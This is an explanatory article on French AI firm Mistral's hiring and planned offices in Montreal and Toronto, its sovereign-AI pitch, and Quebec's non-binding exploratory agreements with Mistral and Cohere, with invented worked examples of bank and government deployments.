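# Mistral's expansion in Canada and its sovereign AI business

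## What is Mistral doing in Canada, and what is sovereign AI?

Mistral is a French artificial intelligence (AI) company that trains large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It sells these models to businesses and governments, along with software and staff to put them to use. In autumn 2026 it was recruiting researchers, engineers and salespeople in Canada and planning offices in Montreal and Toronto. It offers its Canadian customers "sovereign AI", which strictly means AI that a country or organisation can run, inspect, change and keep using without the permission of a foreign government or company. Sellers use the term more loosely, for products that may meet only part of this definition.

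The Logic, a Canadian business and technology news outlet, reported the recruitment on 1 October 2026 in *French firm Mistral is hiring in Canada* (Hemmadi, 2026). The article relied mainly on an interview with Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, at the All In conference in Montreal in September. Most of what is publicly known about Mistral's Canadian business comes from its own executives, so it helps to separate what had already happened from what the company intended to do and what it only asserted.

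### Done, planned and claimed

Mistral had begun hiring in Montreal and had reached an agreement with the Quebec government. France-Élaine Duranceau, the province's digital affairs minister, announced the agreement in June 2026. It is non-binding, so neither side has to buy or deliver anything. Under it, the two sides explore how departments and agencies could use AI to improve services and internal efficiency. Janiewicz told Hemmadi that they were close to settling on specific applications but declined to identify any. As of Hemmadi's report, this was the only Canadian engagement Mistral had announced.

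The offices were still only planned. Montréal International's *Mistral AI selects Montréal for its Canadian hub* (2026), a notice of 25 June from the agency that promotes the city to foreign investors, opens with "It's official" but says Mistral "will be opening an office". Three months later, Hemmadi was still writing about plans, although the agency's company profile, *Mistral*, dates the firm's presence in the region from 2026. The June notice covered only Montreal, while the October report also mentions Toronto.

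According to Janiewicz, Mistral was signing up clients in financial services, energy, manufacturing and the public sector. Apart from the Quebec government, none has been publicly named. *France's Mistral AI is making a push for Canadian talent and business* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported a similar list a year earlier, when Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, described the Canadian industries the firm was targeting. Those targets may well have become clients since, but the only evidence is the word of the executive in charge of sales. Elsewhere, Mistral does name customers, and its website shows the logos of HSBC, BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies and the French defence ministry, among others. The lack of Canadian names is therefore weak evidence that the contracts there are early or small, since banks and energy companies often have their own reasons not to disclose a supplier.

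In order, the main dates are:

- September 2025: Mensch, visiting Montreal, says that Mistral has made its first hire in the city and is looking for customers.
- June 2026: Quebec announces the non-binding agreement, and Mistral announces a Montreal office, its first in Canada.
- 1 October 2026: The Logic reports the wider recruitment and the plan for offices in both Montreal and Toronto.

No second Canadian customer was publicly known by early December 2026. Mistral's next announced expansion was in Asia. Ang (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’*, that Mistral would base its regional headquarters in Singapore and double its staff in the region to 200 by 2027.

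### The company

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and its first employee joined that June. By May 2026 it had 1,000 employees, according to VentureBeat. In September 2026, Mistral reported operations in 20 countries and more than 125 large corporate customers in its funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The news agency AFP described Mistral as Europe's leading developer of AI models and said some of the money was for expansion abroad, in Digital Journal's *French AI firm Mistral valued at 21 bn euros after latest funding* (2026).

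Mistral is one of a handful of companies in the world that train their own AI models, as Hemmadi noted in 2025. Most companies that sell AI to businesses build on somebody else's. Mistral lets customers download many of its models, and it also sells tools that connect a model to the customer's own data, ready-made agents (programs that carry out routine work by themselves), computing capacity, and its engineers' time. Janiewicz called this package "enterprise software transformation", which she contrasted with general-purpose chatbots. In her examples, a bank might automate the identity checks that the law requires for new customers, and a manufacturer might adapt a model to technical knowledge that its competitors don't have.

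Mistral's models are good but not the best available. Mistral had professional annotators rate the coding work of five models without knowing which was which. A preview version of its newest model, Mistral Large 4, came second with 3.74 points out of 5, slightly ahead of three Chinese models. Claude Opus 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, scored 4.22. This was one test, published by Mistral itself, but it gives a rough idea of how much quality a customer gives up in return for control.

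### Models, weights and where they run

A simple example illustrates most of the technical terms in the argument about sovereignty. Suppose an estate agent prices flats at 5,000 dollars per square metre plus 40,000 dollars. This formula is a model, and its two numbers are its weights, also called parameters. The agent found them by adjusting them until the formula fitted past sales, a process called training. Inference is using the finished formula on a new flat, such as one of 60 square metres, which it prices at 340,000 dollars.

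A language model does the same kind of thing with far more numbers. It takes in text, calculates which words or fragments of words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until it has written an answer. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them at each step. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres.

Anyone who knows the estate agent's two numbers can price flats without consulting the agent again. Open-weight models are attractive for the same reason. The developer publishes the weights, and other people can download and run them under a licence. They usually don't get the data behind the weights (in the toy case, the sales records), so they can use and alter the model but can't fully trace how it was made. Many journalists call such models "open source", although strictly speaking that term requires more than publishing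 the weights.

The release of Large 4 shows why access to a model's weights matters. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview that ran on its own machines in Europe. A user in Montreal had to send text across the Atlantic and depended on Mistral for every answer. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, which Euronews covered in *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026), after which an organisation with enough hardware could run the model in its own building. The hardware requirement is substantial, because even at one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill about a terabyte of memory, more than a single AI processor holds.

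Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own data or examples. An agent in Trois-Rivières might find that the Montreal formula overprices local flats, and correct the two numbers using thirty local sales. Fine-tuning takes far less work than training a new model, but the customer needs either the weights or a supplier that offers it as a service. Mensch's example for Quebec was language, since written and spoken French differ between Quebec and France. He told Hemmadi that Mistral would like to capture such differences by working with local governments and businesses, as it had already done with tailored versions for Singapore and Belgium.

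On-premises deployment means running a model on hardware that the customer owns or controls. For example, a Quebec ministry might want software to draft replies to citizens' letters. Running the model on the supplier's servers would send every letter outside the ministry, while running it on a machine in the ministry's own building would keep the letters there, and the supplier would not need to see them. Mistral offers both options, and an intermediate one in which the model runs on computers the customer rents from a cloud company.

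Mistral uses forward-deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation to install and adapt the technology. At the imaginary ministry, such an engineer would connect the model to the archive of old letters, check the drafts with the staff who used to write them, and fix what went wrong. The job can last months. The Logic found Google, Fujitsu and Cohere, a Toronto company that is Mistral's closest Canadian rival, advertising similar roles in Canada after a push by OpenAI. Mistral had its own Montreal vacancy in March 2026, *Applied AI, Forward Deployed Machine Learning Engineer* (2026). Janiewicz argues that without these engineers, customers get stuck with pilot projects that never become working systems. She is probably right, but there is some tension with the promise of independence, because a ministry that holds the weights would still have trouble doing without the supplier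 if only the supplier's engineers understood the system.

### Four kinds of control

The Logic (2025) attributed the demand for sovereign AI partly to economic opportunity and partly to fear that the country behind a critical AI system could switch it off or manipulate it. Mistral developed its sales pitch to Europeans around this fear, and Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) treated Large 4 as a bet on European Union sovereignty in a race between the United States and China. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) also uses the term, in its fourth pillar, "Building the Canadian Sovereign AI Foundation". But a French company is also foreign to a Canadian buyer, so it matters exactly what the buyer controls. The buyer might control any of four separate things, and controlling one doesn't guarantee control of the others.

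The most familiar is control over data, meaning who can read what goes into the model and what comes out. In the ministry's case, that data is the citizens' letters and the draft replies. Suppliers often respond by offering data residency, a promise to store the data in a given territory, but this doesn't determine which country's courts can demand access to it.

Control over the model is the ability to inspect it, change it, or keep it as it is. The supplier of an online service can replace the model with a new version, which may change the tone of a customer's drafts or decline requests that the old version accepted. Mistral emphasizes such refusals. One cybersecurity test asks a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, and Mistral reports that leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, score near zero because they refuse the task. Large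 4 scores 82%. That is an advantage for a security team defending its own network. But the closed models refuse because attackers can use the same skill, and a customer who takes control of the model also becomes responsible for preventing its misuse.

Control over the computers depends on who owns and operates the machines that run inference, and who decides which customers come first when capacity is short. A ministry that holds a model's weights but runs them on rented servers controls the model but not the computers.

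Finally, several parties may each have the power to switch the service off. The supplier can close an account, a cloud company can stop renting out its servers, and a government can order either of them to do so. Mistral gives the example of a security team that loses access to its AI during an attack. Downloaded weights reduce this risk a great deal, because nobody can delete them from the ministry's own servers from abroad. The supplier can still stop providing fixes and new versions, in which case the ministry's model would keep working as before but slowly fall behind newer ones.

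A buyer can have some of these without the others. The Singaporean bank OCBC runs more than 30 internal tools on open models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, Ang reports. If the bank runs them on its own hardware, it controls its data, the computers and whether the models keep running. It can also alter the models as it likes, even though DeepSeek comes from a country whose influence many buyers of sovereign AI want to avoid. But it still can't see everything that went into the training. A Canadian company that uses a closed American model in a data centre outside Montreal may keep all its data in Quebec, but the supplier still decides how the model behaves and whether it keeps running.

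In its September 2026 announcement, Mistral also defined sovereignty as control over four things: data that stay inside the organisation, models that the customer can adapt, computing that is private and predictable, and working systems that the customer can direct and audit. The first three match the data, the model and the computers fairly closely, but the off switch has no separate entry. Mistral does address the idea elsewhere in the announcement, where it promises that customers will never depend on a single vendor's "roadmap, pricing or availability". It makes sense to ask about the off switch separately, though, because a customer who can audit every answer a system gives may still reach that system through an account that someone in another country can close.

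## Whom is Mistral hiring in Canada, and why Montreal?

Mistral has not published how many people it employs in Canada or how many it wants to hire there. The only number on record is the single Montreal hire that Mensch mentioned in September 2025. By contrast, a few months after agreeing to buy the Montreal company Wrk, the Dubai AI firm Ahoy said it would hire 200 people in the city (Nichols, 2026). Mistral has given a figure for its planned growth in Asia, so perhaps it hasn't decided how big the Canadian team should be.

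In 2025, Mensch told Hemmadi that he planned to recruit engineers, salespeople and marketing staff in Montreal. A year later, Hemmadi reported that Mistral was also looking for researchers and developers to improve its technology, expanding the outpost's role beyond finding and serving customers.

### The jobs that face customers

The fullest job description, which Mistral posted in March 2026, is for a forward-deployed engineer in Montreal. Applicants had to be fluent in English and French, hold a master's degree or doctorate in AI or data science, and have at least two years of technical experience with AI products. Mistral wanted people who had fine-tuned language models themselves. They also needed experience with agents or with retrieval systems, which search a customer's documents for relevant passages and give them to the model along with the question.

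The meal and gym allowances were in Canadian dollars and the health insurance came from Sun Life, a Canadian insurer, so Mistral was evidently preparing to employ people in Canada three months before it announced an office. The vacancy had closed by late August, though that doesn't prove anyone was hired. Job boards differ on where the engineer had to work. A copy of the March posting by Mistral AI (2026) is marked hybrid, with some time on site, while a May listing by Mistral is marked on-site.

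A deployment strategist works between the salespeople and the engineers. This person runs workshops with a customer's executives, helps them decide what to automate, estimates what it would be worth, and leads the pilot project, spending 30 to 60% of the time travelling. Mistral posted two versions of its *AI Deployment Strategist* job ad in the first half of 2026. In February, it was looking for its "first AI Deployment Strategist in Canada", with at least six years' experience in a field such as consulting or technical sales, for a hybrid job. In June, it asked for only two years' experience, no longer described the hire as the first, and listed the job as in-office. It also wanted someone who had built and deployed AI applications, whereas in February it had asked only for a talent for prototypes. Mistral may have filled the senior post and started adding people under it, or it may have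 failed to find anyone and reduced the experience it required.

The strategist is partly a salesperson. Mistral would like applicants to know MEDDPICC, a checklist sales teams use to judge whether a deal is likely to close. It expects strategists to look for more business with existing customers. They work alongside account executives, the salespeople responsible for a customer's contract. Applicants also need technical knowledge, since the longest timed interview is an hour on the technical details of language models.

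Near the end of both versions of the job posting, Mistral says the new hire will help in "making Mistral an indispensable partner for our customers". That goal is odd for Mistral because it sells independence. But recruitment copy deserves limited weight, and most software companies want to keep their customers.

### Siva Reddy's research team

On 1 October 2026, the day Hemmadi's article appeared, the computer scientist Siva Reddy said he had joined Mistral to build a team in Montreal and across Canada that would work on safe, capable and open language models. Reddy is an assistant professor of computer science and linguistics at McGill University in Montreal. He is also a core member of Mila, the Montreal AI research institute founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. His appointment is the best evidence that Mistral wants to do research in Canada as well as sell there.

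Reddy seems to have kept his academic positions. In late November, his Mila profile, *Siva Reddy*, still listed his McGill and Mila posts and didn't mention Mistral. Such pages can be out of date, and McGill University's *Siva Reddy*, which confirms his professorship, dates from May, before he joined Mistral. There is no public information on how he divides his time or whether he has taken leave.

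Reddy has combined a professorship with a company job before. According to ServiceNow's *Siva Reddy*, he was also a research scientist at the American business-software company. Mila's *Siva Reddy Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellow* (2026) reports that he thanked his ServiceNow colleagues when he won the fellowship, a prize for promising researchers. Three of that year's 126 winners were in Canada. Building a new team probably takes more of a professor's time than doing research in an existing one, though, and his Mila profile lists more than a dozen students and postdoctoral researchers.

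His recent work suggests what "safe" and "open" might mean in practice. One paper, LACUNA, is about removing personal information from a trained model. Reddy and his co-authors planted details of invented people in chosen weights of two open models, with one billion and seven billion weights. Because they knew where the details were, they could check whether existing removal methods changed the right weights, and found that the methods mostly did not. The models stopped giving the details in their answers, but the information could come back under attack. A simple method worked well when the researchers aimed it at the correct weights. The experiment required access to the weights, so outsiders could not have run it on a closed model.

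Another paper, HEAMS, tests the memory systems that let AI agents keep information from one conversation to the next. The best-performing systems sometimes did badly on privacy and security. Restricting what an agent could recall reduced inappropriate disclosures but also made it less helpful. A bank whose agent deals with many clients would face that trade-off. These papers don't show what Reddy's team will build at Mistral, but customers with sensitive data would have uses for such research.

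### An engineer's work from first meeting to daily use

The forward-deployed engineer's job mostly explains why Mistral needs people in Montreal even though anyone can download many of its models. In the example below, the tasks come from the March posting, but the bank and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a Montreal bank must check who owns each company that wants to open an account. Clerks read the incorporation papers, compare the names with the application form, and look for owners hidden behind other companies. The executives have asked Mistral for a chatbot. The engineer, who joins calls with customers before any sale, suggests starting with the ownership checks instead, because they take a lot of staff time, a clerk can catch a mistake before it does harm, and the bank has many old cases with known answers.

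The engineer first runs the model on 1,000 of those old cases, and it identifies the right owners in 870. The 130 failures matter more than the score, and the engineer reads them one by one with an experienced clerk. In 70 of them, the model misread an old type of registry document. In another 40, it lacked the bank's own rule for holding companies. The remaining 20 have no common cause.

The two main problems need different solutions. Adding the holding-company rule to the model's written instructions takes an afternoon and fixes 35 of the 40 cases. For the registry documents, the engineer fine-tunes the model on several hundred corrected examples, which fixes 55 of the 70. These examples must not come from the 1,000 test cases, or the test would only measure whether the model had memorized the answers. After both fixes, 40 failures remain, so the model is right in 96% of the cases.

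The bank now has a good demonstration, and many projects stop there. The clerks won't use the model if they have to copy text into a separate window, so the engineer connects it to the bank's account-opening software, where the owners' names appear next to the scanned page they came from. The bank's security staff decide who can see which files and what the system must log. For a month, the clerks also do every check by hand and note where they disagree with the model. Meanwhile, the deployment strategist measures how long each file takes and reports this to the executives, who will decide whether to pay for more.

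If the pilot goes well, the clerks start relying on the system and give most of their attention to doubtful files. When Mistral releases a new model, somebody has to run the 1,000 cases again before the bank switches, because a model that is better on average may be worse at reading Quebec registry documents. The engineer also tells Mistral's researchers about failures the bank couldn't fix itself, a duty listed in the March posting.

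An engineer in Paris could do some of this over video calls, despite the six-hour time difference. But much of what the engineer needs to know isn't written down and has to come from the clerks, often in French. On-premises deployment makes remote work harder still, because if the bank's files never leave its own machines, Mistral can't examine failures from France. Somebody with permission to see the files has to work inside the bank. The more control over its data a customer insists on, the more it needs a supplier's staff nearby, at least until its own people can take over.

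Janiewicz makes a similar argument when she compares Mistral with Chinese suppliers. She told Ang that a working system needs the model, the technology that turns it into applications, and forward-deployed engineering, and that Chinese offers usually lack at least one of these. She has an interest in saying so, because Chinese open models are strong and Mistral needs to give customers another reason to choose it. Her argument also doesn't settle whether embedded engineers earn more than they cost.

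### The reasons for Montreal

In June 2026, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's senior vice-president for global affairs, gave La Presse three reasons for the Montreal office. According to Montréal International's summary of the interview, Mistral wanted to grow faster in Canada, hire qualified local people and form partnerships with organizations such as Mila. Mensch, who spent a few months as a research intern at McGill in 2014, had already praised the concentration of talent in the city. Mistral also employed scientists who had trained at Mila, but they worked in its offices elsewhere.

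Language is the other stated attraction. Most businesses in Quebec must operate principally in French, as Hemmadi noted, and a Paris company can easily offer them engineers, contracts and training in French. Adapting its models to Quebec French is another selling point.

The best available figures on the workforce come from Montréal International's *Préserver le leadership du Grand Montréal en IA* (2025). Although the agency now advertises Mistral's arrival to other investors as a success story, its study calls the local pool of AI talent modest in size. Using LinkedIn profiles from August 2025, the agency counted 46,535 people with AI skills in Greater Montreal, the fewest of the eight North American regions it compared. Toronto had 169,479 and San Francisco 362,212.

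The count covers about 40 skills, including data mining and the programming language Perl, so it includes many people who could not train a language model. It also leaves out everyone who works in higher education, including professors like Reddy. In its general sales pitch, Montréal International puts the workforce at more than 48,000 and also cites 1,400 researchers and experts at Mila and 24,000 students in AI-related programmes across Quebec. The figures for researchers and students are probably more relevant to Mistral, although only a fraction of the students will work on language models.

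About 12% of the people in the LinkedIn count for Montreal have a doctorate, against 6% in Toronto. Toronto still has more doctorate holders, roughly 10,000 to Montreal's 5,600, because its workforce is much larger. The case for Montreal has to rest mainly on who Montreal's doctorate holders are and which research groups they come from.

Lower costs may also have drawn Mistral to Montreal, though the company hasn't given this as a reason. According to an estimate in Montréal International's study, an AI company would spend 14% more on wages and rent in Toronto than in Montreal, and 142% more in San Francisco. The lower costs help an investment agency attract companies, but lower wages also make it easier for competitors to hire people away.

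The planned Toronto office probably has more to do with customers. Most of Canada's largest banks are run from Toronto, and Mistral wants banks as clients. The market around them is also growing. According to the Vector Institute's *Ontario's AI Ecosystem Snapshot 2025/2026* (2026), 52% of firms in the province have a company-wide AI strategy or are considering one. Vector, Toronto's counterpart to Mila, has its own reasons to present Ontario's AI industry in a good light. But if half of these firms are still only considering a strategy, Mistral's deployment strategists have plenty to do.

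### Competition for the same people

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere all have labs in Montreal. Mensch knew this when he started hiring there, and he was used to recruiting from other companies whenever Mistral entered a new city. He told Hemmadi that Mistral was "in the middle of" a talent war.

Cohere made some of the same moves in Montreal before Mistral did. It announced an office there in July 2025, when it had seven employees in Quebec, and expected to triple its staff in the city within a year, according to Mila (2025). That would still be only about twenty people. Cohere announced a partnership with Mila on the same day, and in May 2026 Mila (2026) described plans for a second partnership, to test how well AI models handle French and its cultural context in Quebec. A month later, Mistral named Mila as a partner it wanted. Mila can work with both companies, but they will be recruiting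 from many of the same students.

Cohere also hired Joëlle Pineau, one of the city's best-known research leaders and the former head of Meta's AI research laboratory, as its chief AI officer. People at her level change jobs fairly often, but Montréal International's study suggests that ordinary employees may be harder to recruit. One interviewee said that Quebec workers often stay with the same employer for five, ten or fifteen years, and another called the local talent pool fairly captive. These remarks come from a set of ten interviews, so they are hardly conclusive. If they are right, Mistral may find it easier to recruit new graduates than to hire from other employers.

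### Do foreign laboratories keep talent in Canada?

Foreign AI companies have been opening labs in Montreal for a decade, and Canadians have argued about the effects for nearly as long. Supporters say the labs give researchers a reason to stay. Critics answer that these researchers work for foreign shareholders, when they might have joined or founded a Canadian company.

Statistics Canada researchers used tax records to see whether science and engineering graduates stayed in the country, and found that retention had improved over the previous decade, as The Logic (2025) reported. Among people who graduated between 2015 and 2020, 88.9% of domestic graduates and 63.6% of international graduates were still filing Canadian taxes three years later, according to Decoder.ca's *Most STEM Graduates Stay in Canada, StatCan Finds* (2025). But retention was lowest among people with doctorates and graduates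 of top-ranked universities, the people AI laboratories want. For somebody finishing a doctorate at McGill, a research job at Mistral in Montreal could be an alternative to one in California or at Mistral in Paris.

Hugo Larochelle's career shows how this can work. *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he opened Google's Brain laboratory in Montreal in November 2016 and led research there for years. In September 2025 he became Mila's scientific director. He said in BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* that he expected his experience of managing independent researchers at Google to help him run the institute. A foreign company had kept him in the city until a local institution needed him. Pineau's move from Meta to Cohere similarly benefited a Canadian company. Both are unusually prominent,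 though, and the researchers who left Montreal laboratories for ones abroad make less appealing examples.

The critics' best evidence is about companies. Canada has 10% of the world's top AI researchers but receives less than 2% of global venture capital investment in AI, according to a report by Mila and the consultancy Bain that Patriquin (2026) covered. Two-thirds of the most promising Canadian-led startups are headquartered abroad. Montreal's Element AI was supposed to become a national champion, but ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for $230 million. In a smaller case, Twitter bought a startup that Larochelle had co-founded before he went to Google.

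It is hard to blame the laboratories for most of this. The two-thirds figure refers to founders who based their companies abroad, and a shortage of investors at home would explain it at least as well as Google or Meta hiring researchers. Mila and Bain's *Canada’s AI moment is now* (2026) urges Canada to turn more of its research into companies. Stéphane Marceau, who runs Mila's venture arm and co-wrote the report, told The Logic that Mila was seriously exploring starting a venture capital fund. That makes him an interested party, but it also suggests that he thinks the main shortage is of money and founders.

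The critics make a better point about public funding for training. The Quebec government gave Mila 36 million dollars in February to strengthen AI research and talent (Mila, 2026). Reddy holds a research chair from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which renewed it in 2025 (CIFAR, *Siva Reddy*). Ottawa supports these chairs partly so that their holders will train future AI leaders (McGill University, *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). The public will have subsidized a French company's research if Mistral takes up most of Reddy's time, but if he continues to teach and supervise, the public will keep most of what it paid for and his students will gain a possible employer.

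The most important factor is what the new employees would have done otherwise, which neither set of figures measures. The tax records show where graduates live, regardless of employer, and the Mila and Bain figures show where companies have their headquarters. Mistral will probably hire some doctoral graduates who would otherwise have left for San Francisco, which is a gain for Montreal even if the employer is French. It will probably also hire some engineers who would otherwise have joined Cohere, which is a loss to the Canadian industry, though not to the city.

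The investment agency also seems to have been ambivalent. In October 2025, Montréal International's study listed the leading developers of language models in the United States, China and France among the threats to the city's position in AI. Eight months later, the agency welcomed Mistral, France's leading developer, to Montreal.

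## What has the Quebec government agreed to?

Quebec has agreed to explore uses of AI with Mistral, but it has not agreed to buy anything. The agreement is meant to improve services and efficiency. According to the government's release, quoted by Montréal International, it is also meant to "inform the government's strategic thinking on digital sovereignty", along with technological autonomy and the responsible use of AI. Quebec could achieve that policy aim without ever running a Mistral model, for instance by using what it learned to set better terms for other suppliers.

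In its profile of Mistral, Montréal International links the agreement to Quebec's wish for public institutions to keep control of their data and strategic infrastructure. Of the four kinds of control described earlier, this covers the data and probably the computers, but not the model or the off switch, where downloadable weights help most. The omission may not mean much, because this is an investment agency's paraphrase.

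Neither Hemmadi nor Montréal International gives a signing date, duration or sum for the agreement. It may well involve no money, because Quebec signed a similar agreement with Cohere in the same month and said it had no financial implications.

### The agreement with Cohere

Quebec announced the Cohere agreement on 9 June. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec partners with Canadian artificial intelligence company Cohere* (2026), the two sides will hold workshops and discussions about what AI can and can't do in public administration and how the government could deploy it in a controlled way. BetaKit's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* adds that Cohere will help the government think about digital sovereignty and responsible use of AI. This is almost the same purpose as in the Mistral release.

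| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | June 2026, by the 25th | 9 June 2026 |
| Quebec's side | Government of Quebec, through Duranceau | Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology, also under Duranceau |
| Legal form | Non-binding collaboration agreement | Memorandum of understanding, not a contract |
| Activities | Exploring uses in departments and agencies | Exchanges, workshops and discussions |
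| Money | No figure reported | No financial implications |
| Duration | No figure reported | No figure reported |
| Stated reason for choosing the company | None reported | Partly that it is Canadian and has offices in Montreal |

The clearest difference is in the last row. Duranceau said that working with a leading Canadian company would help Quebec make informed choices in line with its vision of digital sovereignty. The government also invoked digital sovereignty for its agreement with Mistral, which is not Canadian. Being Canadian evidently helps a supplier in Quebec but is not required.

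Both companies can fit Quebec's official idea of sovereignty. In a policy statement, the province's digital ministry, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, wrote that data sovereignty means data are subject to the laws of the country where they are located. The statement's goals are to strengthen Quebec's digital autonomy and maximize the economic benefit to the province. A French company that runs its model in a Quebec data centre and employs people in Montreal could contribute to both goals. But the ministry's definition is weaker than the one at the start of this article. It doesn't cover whether the supplier can cut off the service, and a foreign court may still be able to demand data stored in Quebec.

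### Quebec's bargaining position

Signing with both companies probably strengthened Quebec's bargaining position. Each supplier knows the government is talking to a competitor, and Quebec hasn't promised either of them a sale. The government can give both the same problem and compare the results before it writes a tender. It was facing criticism for cost overruns on four healthcare software contracts, some of them with American companies. BetaKit suggested this as a motive, since an exploratory agreement might help the government define a project better before spending money on it.

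This advantage could disappear quickly once a ministry starts building. If Mistral's engineers spend six months connecting a model to a ministry's files, Cohere would have to redo much of that work to replace them, so Mistral could charge more at renewal. Open weights would help only with the model itself. To keep its advantage, Quebec would need to own the surrounding software and the test cases, and have its own staff learn how both work.

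The free workshops also benefit the suppliers, who learn about the ministries' problems before any competitor sees a tender and can influence what officials consider a good solution. This advantage may matter less between Mistral and Cohere, which both have it, than for a small Quebec company that has neither an agreement nor access. The Mistral agreement is non-binding, so it doesn't entitle Quebec to a particular price or to work from any of Mistral's engineers.

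### The administration that Mistral hopes to serve

Quebec's public sector had many AI projects before Mistral arrived. By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 of them, according to *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*, a Journal de Joliette article based on an interview with Jonathan Kelly, the assistant deputy minister responsible for AI. The projects vary widely in size and include automation, image processing, forecasting and decision support. The total is better evidence of interest than of results because it doesn't show how many projects are in daily use.

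Kelly's example of a conversational project was an assistant for call-centre staff. A citizen phones with a question, and the employee asks the AI where to find the answer instead of searching for it by hand. The government wants to get such tools working well internally before it offers them to the public. Kelly gave no date and said each ministry or agency would decide when its tools were ready.

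The caution is understandable, because an earlier public chatbot project had failed. In February 2024 Éric Caire, then digital minister, announced three pilot projects. Two would automate invoice processing and civil servants' insurance forms. The third was a chatbot to help people find datasets on the government's open-data portal, Données Québec. In July 2026, L'Écho de Laval carried a report that the government had abandoned automation and AI projects, including a chatbot for its main website, Québec.ca, after the pilots ran into significant difficulties.

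The reasons come from an internal note of November 2024, which a journalist obtained through an access-to-information request. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2026) replied on 10 July to a request for the pilots' results. The chatbot was slow and had trouble holding a fluent conversation, handling complex requests and recovering from errors. The note also described the products on the market as immature. They made it easy to build a generic chatbot quickly, but anything complex or specific to the government needed further development, which was even harder with open-source technology.

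Language models have improved a lot since November 2024, so the complaints about fluency and errors probably matter much less now. The complaint about further development still applies, because a better model doesn't automatically have access to a ministry's files or rules. It is also the complaint most relevant to Mistral, which sells open models together with engineers to do this kind of work. Quebec's failed pilots are a reason to hire those engineers if they are good, but a reason to choose a simpler closed product if Quebec can't afford to keep them.

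Quebec has made two other arrangements that could help it judge suppliers. One is a test bed at Université Laval in Quebec City, a secure environment for testing AI on real government problems. It is also meant to develop the knowledge, skills and practices that public services need to adopt AI responsibly. Université Laval (2026) described the agreement on 21 August and quoted Duranceau, who expected the university's expertise to speed up experiments. A university also has less reason than a supplier to favour a particular product.

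On 14 July, Duranceau and Nate Glubish, Alberta's technology minister, announced the other arrangement, a five-year agreement between their provinces to share knowledge about AI in government, with no money attached (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Quebec and Alberta announce plan to work together to deploy AI*). "So why start from scratch, each on our own?" Duranceau asked in an interview carried by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station. If Alberta has already tried a supplier, Quebec could learn about that supplier's prices and failures from Alberta instead of from a salesperson, provided Alberta's contracts allow it to share them.

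All this falls under a strategy for AI in public administration, which the Gouvernement du Québec (2021) launched on 30 June 2021 and which runs until 2026. *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (Gouvernement du Québec, 2025) adds a list of priorities for the strategy's final years and ties them to principles for responsible use. A Mistral project might eventually appear in *Portrait public des utilisations de l'IA*, a public inventory of the administration's AI uses.

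### From an agreement to a working system

After a workshop with Mistral, an agency still has many steps to complete before call-centre staff can use an assistant every day. The example below goes through those steps with an invented agency and invented numbers.

Suppose the agency pays family benefits and answers 400,000 calls a year, averaging nine minutes each. Employees spend much of that time searching a long manual while the caller waits. The agency and Mistral choose this problem because the calls are frequent, the manual already exists, and an employee can catch a bad answer before the caller hears it.

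They then have to decide what information the assistant will receive. In one design, the employee types a question such as "Can separated parents split the benefit?" and the assistant finds the relevant rule and drafts an answer. This design might need no personal information. In a more ambitious design, the assistant listens to the call and looks up rules automatically, so it would record names, incomes and perhaps details of a divorce. Mistral could offer either design because it sells speech transcription.

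This choice largely determines how difficult the privacy assessment will be. Quebec's public-sector access and privacy law requires a public body to assess the privacy risks before it acquires or develops a system that handles personal information. The assessment must be proportionate to the sensitivity and amount of that information. For the typed questions, the agency would mainly have to make sure employees don't enter callers' names out of habit. For the listening assistant, it would have to justify recording the calls, decide how long to keep the transcripts, and control who can read them.

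If personal information will leave Quebec, the agency must also consider the law at the destination, conclude that the information will be adequately protected there, and have a written agreement with the recipient. The same rules apply when it hires a company outside the province to handle the information. Toronto counts as outside Quebec just as Paris does, so Cohere is not automatically exempt. Running the model on the agency's own servers would mostly avoid these requirements, but they would probably apply again if an engineer in Paris opened a call transcript to investigate a fault.

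The June agreement doesn't replace procurement, which comes next. Quebec normally requires a public call for tenders for large contracts, with exceptions such as when only one supplier can do the job. Agencies have more freedom to choose a company directly for smaller contracts. Mistral could therefore get a small paid pilot without a competition but still have to compete for the full system. The requirements in a tender can largely determine the outcome in advance. An agency that asks for model weights it can keep and run itself excludes most closed models, but many more suppliers could bid if it only required data to be stored in Canada.

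Outsiders can partly follow this stage. In response to a request about its contracts with the IT company CGI, Quebec's French-language ministry said it publishes all contracts worth $25,000 or more on the government's electronic tendering system (Ministère de la Langue française, 2026). If other departments do the same, even a modest Mistral contract should appear there.

Before the pilot, the agency could give Mistral's and Cohere's systems the same few hundred old questions and have experienced staff grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The agency should also test a better search engine for the manual, because that might provide most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. It would then pilot the best of the three in the call centre, assigning it to shifts at random because employees who volunteer for a new tool may already be faster than their colleagues.

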